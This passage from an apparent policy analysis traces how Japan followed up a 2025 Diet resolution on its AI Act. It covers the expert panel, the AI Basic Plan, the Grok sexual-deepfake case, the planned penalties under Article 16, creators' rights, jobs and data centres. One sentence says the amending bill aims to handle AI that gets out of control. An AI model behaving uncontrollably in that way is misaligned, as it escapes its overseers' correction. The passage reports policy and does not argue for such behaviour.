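Point 20 does not go as far as Reiwa wanted. It concerns infringements, and a developer that trains a model lawfully under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act does not infringe copyright. The point's reference to legislation allows the government to reconsider that article, but the committee did not ask it to.

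### Deadlines, reports and military use

Neither committee set a date for anything. The closest the upper house text comes is an "early date" for the expert panel and calls for speed in handling incidents. The requirement for constant review is less demanding than it sounds, because the government has no deadline to miss.

The resolution also does not call for the government to report back to the Diet on any of the twenty points. Committees did request such reports on a defence bill in the same session. The 2025 Diet report of the Constitutional Democrats (立憲民主党) describes the bill as setting common domestic rules for future agreements with other countries' forces, so that the Diet would no longer debate a separate law for each. The lower house resolution asked the government to report each new agreement to the security committee and seek its opinion, and the upper house resolution asked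 for a report to the foreign affairs and defence committee. A similar request on AI, perhaps for a yearly account of Article 16 investigations, would have given members a regular occasion to ask what officials had found.

The twenty points also contain nothing on weapons or the armed forces, although Inoue had demanded a ban on military use on the day the committee adopted them. The closest passage is the statement on human dignity in point 1, which repeats a sentence the lower house had adopted in April. A critic could use it to argue against a weapon that selects human targets, but the committee did not make that connection.

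## Where the positions part, and what has been done since

By December 2026 the government had done much of what the committee asked for in May 2025, but there is little evidence that it acted because of the resolution. Few documents cite the resolution, and ministers have rarely invoked it. Ministers also had their own plans, advisers pressed for similar measures, and the technology changed quickly.

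On 2 June 2025, five days after the bill passed, Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru joined the AI Strategy Council for half an hour to discuss the Act and the next steps. 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists an outline of the Act and a note on how to proceed among the meeting's papers, but not the resolution. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the new expert panel's first four meetings and its sixth, held between September 2025 and June 2026, don't mention the resolution either. These minutes are summaries, so they could have left out a member's mention of it.

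### The panel, the plan and the Guidelines

Point 18's request for an expert panel is the easiest to check. Sixteen members attended the panel's first meeting in September 2025, a week after the AI Strategic Headquarters first met, and elected the AI researcher Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo as chair. Seven came from companies, including Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI. The panel also had the ethical and social expertise the committee wanted. According to the Cabinet Office, Ema Arisa of the University of Tokyo asked for the AI Basic Plan to mention the dignity of each person, and Harayama Yuko, who heads an international AI expert centre in Tokyo, wanted early protection for teenagers. No member came from a trade union or a victims' organisation, which is a gap given the subjects of points 4 and 5.

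Onoda Kimi, the minister for AI strategy, told the Cabinet Office panel that in one week of November 2025 the public sent 603 comments on the outline of the plan and 352 on the outline of the Guidelines. She said the comments on the Guidelines were mostly about false information and intellectual property. The headquarters adopted the Guidelines on 19 December, and the Cabinet adopted the first plan four days later. A second plan followed on 14 July 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers. Onoda's predecessor, Kiuchi, had already promised in September 2025 to revise the plan at least once a year for the time being, so the second plan may not be a result of point 16, though it looks like the constant review which that point calls for.

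The consultation on the second plan lasted five days and drew about 9,000 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the lawyer Fukuoka Shinnosuke suspected that AI bots had written many of them and asked for countermeasures.

It was less clear whether firms followed the Guidelines. In November 2025 and again in December, Ikegai Naoto, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, called for monitoring. Naganuma Miho of NEC wanted the government to recognize firms for voluntary openness as well as collect reports of accidents. Naganuma also welcomed the Cabinet Office's decision to build parts of the Hiroshima reporting framework into the Guidelines, a step that fits the aim of point 15.

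### Firms that refuse, and firms abroad

The committee left room in points 14 and 19 for measures stronger than advice. The first well-known test of relying on advice alone came within eight months of the committee's vote.

In January 2026, X users were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. On 16 January Onoda said the government had asked X Corp for immediate improvements and had received no reply, according to a Reuters report carried by The Vibes in *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). Kwaak (2026) reported in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* that the government threatened "all possible measures", its sternest warning yet. Article 16 of the Act allows such requests, but the Act provides no stronger measure if a company ignores them.

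xAI did change Grok, but the timing makes it hard to credit Japan. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had blocked all X users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It had already limited image generation and editing the week before. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the block to widespread criticism, and regulators in several other countries had already acted. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but by Onoda's account X Corp had not answered it.

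The panel's doubts about Article 16 grew over the following months. In April Ikegai pointed out to the Cabinet Office that the article provides only for voluntary information gathering, and said the problem was how to make guidance and advice effective. Okada Atsushi, a lawyer on the panel, thought officials should first make better use of the existing law by quickly investigating malicious infringements. In its July draft of the second plan, the Cabinet Office took up both ideas, promising to use Article 16 more nimbly and to review the Act itself actively and continuously.

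A working group of seven, led by the law professor Shishido Joji, began that review on 28 October 2026. Its members said Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). One difficulty was that the article assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, so officials may not be able to use it to demand a report before any harm has occurred. Industry-specific laws don't help much either, since they mostly cover the use of AI rather than the development and testing of models. Other members warned against putting every AI problem into the Act, and against vague criteria that would leave companies unsure whether they were covered.

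In its draft outline of 18 November, the group wrote that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun noted that the outline did not name the businesses or describe the investigations. Still, this is an official admission that the voluntary system had failed with at least some firms.

The outline proposes a narrow remedy. Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information. The state could recommend measures and then order them. Penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a provider would face one for defying a request or an order, but not simply for neglecting a safety measure. The rules would cover foreign services once people in Japan used them to a certain extent. The outline did not set the performance threshold or the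 size of the penalties. For comparison, the group had looked at the EU's AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and American state laws with civil penalties of up to $1 million.

The group heard from six companies on 11 November, and they disagreed about how far the rules should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including risk reports every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that rules would burden only domestic firms if they did not reach foreign providers. Nihon Jiji Shimbun found that the outline overlapped with much of what the companies had asked for.

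On 27 November the government presented an outline of the amending bill, which it planned to finalise early and submit to the Diet, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. It was also meant to deal with AI that gets out of control, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which cited the Kyodo news agency.

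The proposals resemble point 19 and other parts of the resolution, but the resolution may not have prompted them. The working group wanted legislation only for risks that existing law cannot handle and that have begun to take concrete form, which is close to the committee's test. The outline also protects trade secrets and avoids duplicate reporting, like points 13 and 15. The outline's stated reasons were growing fears about misuse since early 2026, the laws of other jurisdictions and the refusals under Article 16. Companies had asked for the same protections a week earlier, and the review clause in the Act gave the government all the authority it needed to start.

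There has been less progress on point 14. The new duties would cover misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. They don't include chatbots that edit photographs to undress people. If the bill keeps to the outline, officials dealing with another case like Grok's could still only ask the company for answers, which it could decline to give.

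The Cabinet Office could settle much of the argument by publishing its own figures on how many firms it has approached under Article 16, how many refused, where they were based, and how many changed a product after receiving advice. If most refusals came from companies with no office in Japan, a domestic penalty might not help much unless the government could also collect it.

### Whether existing law is enough against deepfake pornography

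The planned amendment leaves sexual deepfakes to other laws, so curbing them will depend largely on how well those laws work. The government had been content to rely on those laws, with Article 16 as a fallback, while the Constitutional Democrats had wanted the bill itself to address sexual deepfakes.

Nobody on the expert panel treated the adequacy of existing law as settled. At the first meeting, Ikegai asked for a check across all the relevant laws. In December 2025, Okada Atsushi told the Cabinet Office panel that the government should work out what existing law could and could not do about deepfakes, decide whether more was needed, and tell the public. Okada said that work on sexual deepfakes of minors was proceeding on a timetable, but that the government also had a duty to tell people its position on the rest.

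The Grok case showed why, because many of the disputed images put real people into bikinis or similar clothing. These images were humiliating but not necessarily nude, and laws written with obscene pictures in mind are least certain to apply to them. A picture that puts a real pupil's face on a synthetic body raises a different difficulty, since a court may have to decide whether it depicts a real child at all.

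The July 2026 draft plan listed deepfakes among the problems that had worried the public in the preceding six months. Its measures were mostly supportive. The Cabinet Office proposed more public advice desks for people harmed by AI, better complaint handling by companies, and money for technology that marks or detects AI-made content. For young people it promised steps "as necessary", led by the Children and Families Agency. In point 5, the committee had asked for criminal complaints to be made less painful. An advice desk may help someone decide whether to go to the police, but it doesn't by itself meet that request. These measures also didn't include a new offence or a deadline for websites to delete images.

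Panel members found weaknesses in this approach. In June Ikegai said the plan had too little on gender-based violence, an area where European and American lawmakers were ahead. Yamaguchi Shinichi, who studies online information, warned the Cabinet Office that detection and watermarking tend to become a race between people who make fakes and people who look for them. Yamaguchi wanted users to be able to check whether content was AI-made while using a social network. That would help against false news, but sexual deepfakes harm victims even when every viewer knows the images are fake.

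Officials from the National Police Agency observed the panel's meetings, but their only statement in these minutes is about using AI in police work. A rise in police cases would not prove the law inadequate, because more victims might be coming forward or officers might be enforcing the law better. It would be more useful to track which offence the police used for each complaint, how many complaints they dropped because no offence fitted, and how long the images stayed online. If many cases failed because no offence applied, the Constitutional Democrats would have the better argument. If most failed because a foreign site ignored a deletion request, a new crime in Japan would do little, and the government would still face the problem in point 14.

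### Creators, voices and training data

Reiwa Shinsengumi and the government disagreed about consent. The party wanted tighter copyright rules on AI training, while the government preferred to keep copyright law unchanged and use it alongside technology and contracts.

The government's intellectual property panel had the lower house resolution among its papers, which is the clearest link between the Diet's requests and later policy. This does not show that anyone changed a proposal because of the resolution. The panel had the April text, which did not include the upper house's later addition on rights holders.

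In November 2025 the panel's secretariat said it wanted AI companies to disclose more about their data and was looking for ways to get creators paid through licences, according to the Cabinet Office. It would also consider certification for generative AI and follow court rulings in Japan and abroad. A month later it said it would begin with non-binding guidelines and try to win public understanding for them. By June 2026 it had drafted a code of principles for AI firms and held a public consultation, and was collecting ministries' views. The Cabinet Office described the goal as AI that both rights holders and users could trust, with suitable payment to rights holders.

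If a developer follows it, a code like this can help an illustrator find out whether the developer used a particular collection of pictures, but it cannot give the illustrator a right to refuse training that Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits. Even a good code therefore does not resolve Reiwa's central objection.

The expert panel was divided on creators' interests. Sadoshima Yohei, who runs the creators' agency Cork, said in November 2025 that American AI firms were shaping the rules through the courts while Japanese publishers did little more than complain, and that the state could not leave the matter to business. Sadoshima also spoke up for artists who work with AI, who risk public criticism in Japan while foreign platforms take much of the money. Okada Atsushi thought a simple fight between copyright owners and AI companies could hollow out both industries. In the Cabinet Office's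 April minutes, Okada proposed investigating malicious infringers under the Act and making licensing easier for owners willing to sell.

The government went further on voices. In the July draft plan, it promised to write guidelines on how tort law applies when someone uses a person's voice without permission, including breaches of publicity rights. It also said it would consider whether new legislation was needed, possibly an amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The Cabinet Office assigned this work to seven ministries and agencies. This is the part of the plan closest to the study requested in point 20, and it could matter a great deal to voice actors. The plan doesn't cite the resolution as the reason, and voice cloning had by then become a public controversy in its own right.

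Several years of earnings data for illustrators and voice actors would help show whether creators need a new law, especially if the data separated people whose work AI can easily imitate from those whose work it can't. The number and price of training licences would also help. If developers sign few licences while the Article 30-4 exception remains in force, it will be hard to argue that contracts can substitute for a new law.

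### Jobs, and the neighbours of data centres

The upper house added jobs and data centres on its own, so its influence should be easiest to see on these two subjects. The government did act on employment. The July draft plan calls for studies of AI's effects on jobs, both where it replaces workers and where it complements them, followed by comprehensive measures based on the results. The Cabinet Office is to lead this work with the labour ministry. The plan also offers retraining, including for a new class of better-paid "advanced essential workers" who use digital tools.

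That is very close to point 4. But Mori Masaya, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, had asked for continuing research on replacement and complementarity in almost the same terms at the expert panel's first meeting. The plan's idea could have come from Mori, from the resolution, or from the wider debate across rich countries.

The panel's members differed on what such studies would find. In December 2025 Mori wanted the government to calm fears that AI takes jobs and to stress how people and AI work together. Six months later Kitano Hiroaki of Sony told the Cabinet Office that AI would continue to replace workers and that Japan should design its institutions on that assumption. Kitano expected Japan's labour shortage to soften the effect and thought high prices for AI services might slow adoption. In April Yamaguchi had raised the other worry in point 4, inequality, saying that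 people with high incomes and more education were using AI more and could pull further ahead.

Retraining helps with some of this, but it doesn't address the warning in point 11 against hasty staff cuts. The government had meanwhile made its own AI system, Gennai, available to some 180,000 officials, and the Cabinet Office wanted public bodies to rebuild their work around AI. The measures for government offices and municipalities cover AI agents, procurement and the automation of tasks, but not what should happen to staff whose tasks disappear.

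Researchers could use payroll records to find out fairly soon whether workers are protected. They would need to compare hiring, pay and departures in similar workplaces before and after those workplaces adopted AI, and find out what retrained workers earned in their next job. Overall unemployment would be a poor guide because Japan is short of labour. It could stay low even while clerical workers moved into worse-paid jobs or companies stopped hiring young people for clerical work.

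Sato Ichiro and Tanaka Kunihiro, the president of Sakura Internet, both reported disputes with residents over data centres. Tanaka told the Cabinet Office panel in April 2026 that these disputes were arising while the world was short of chips and electricity. His company depends on data centres, so he was not speaking as an opponent of them. In November 2025 he had asked for clear guidelines and orderly investment to avoid haphazard building.

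In the July draft plan, the government said it would develop data centres with regard for coexistence with local communities, and spread them around the country through a scheme of designated areas for green industry. Point 9 also uses the word "coexistence". The government may have taken it from there, but it is a stock phrase in Japanese planning, and the plan doesn't mention the resolution. The Cabinet Office's measures for data centres leave out the most concrete part of point 9's request, the information that builders should give residents.

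In June 2026 officials were considering how the rules on hazardous materials should apply to new AI data centres, which use large numbers of lithium-ion batteries, according to the Cabinet Office. A change in the rules could make what operators tell residents more important, since fire was one of the risks Sato wanted operators to explain. A comparison of projects would show whether voluntary explanations are enough. It would cover what each operator told residents, when, and whether the project still ended in a dispute. If early and full disclosure made little difference, the residents' real objection would probably be to the site itself, and the government would need siting rules rather than better explanations.
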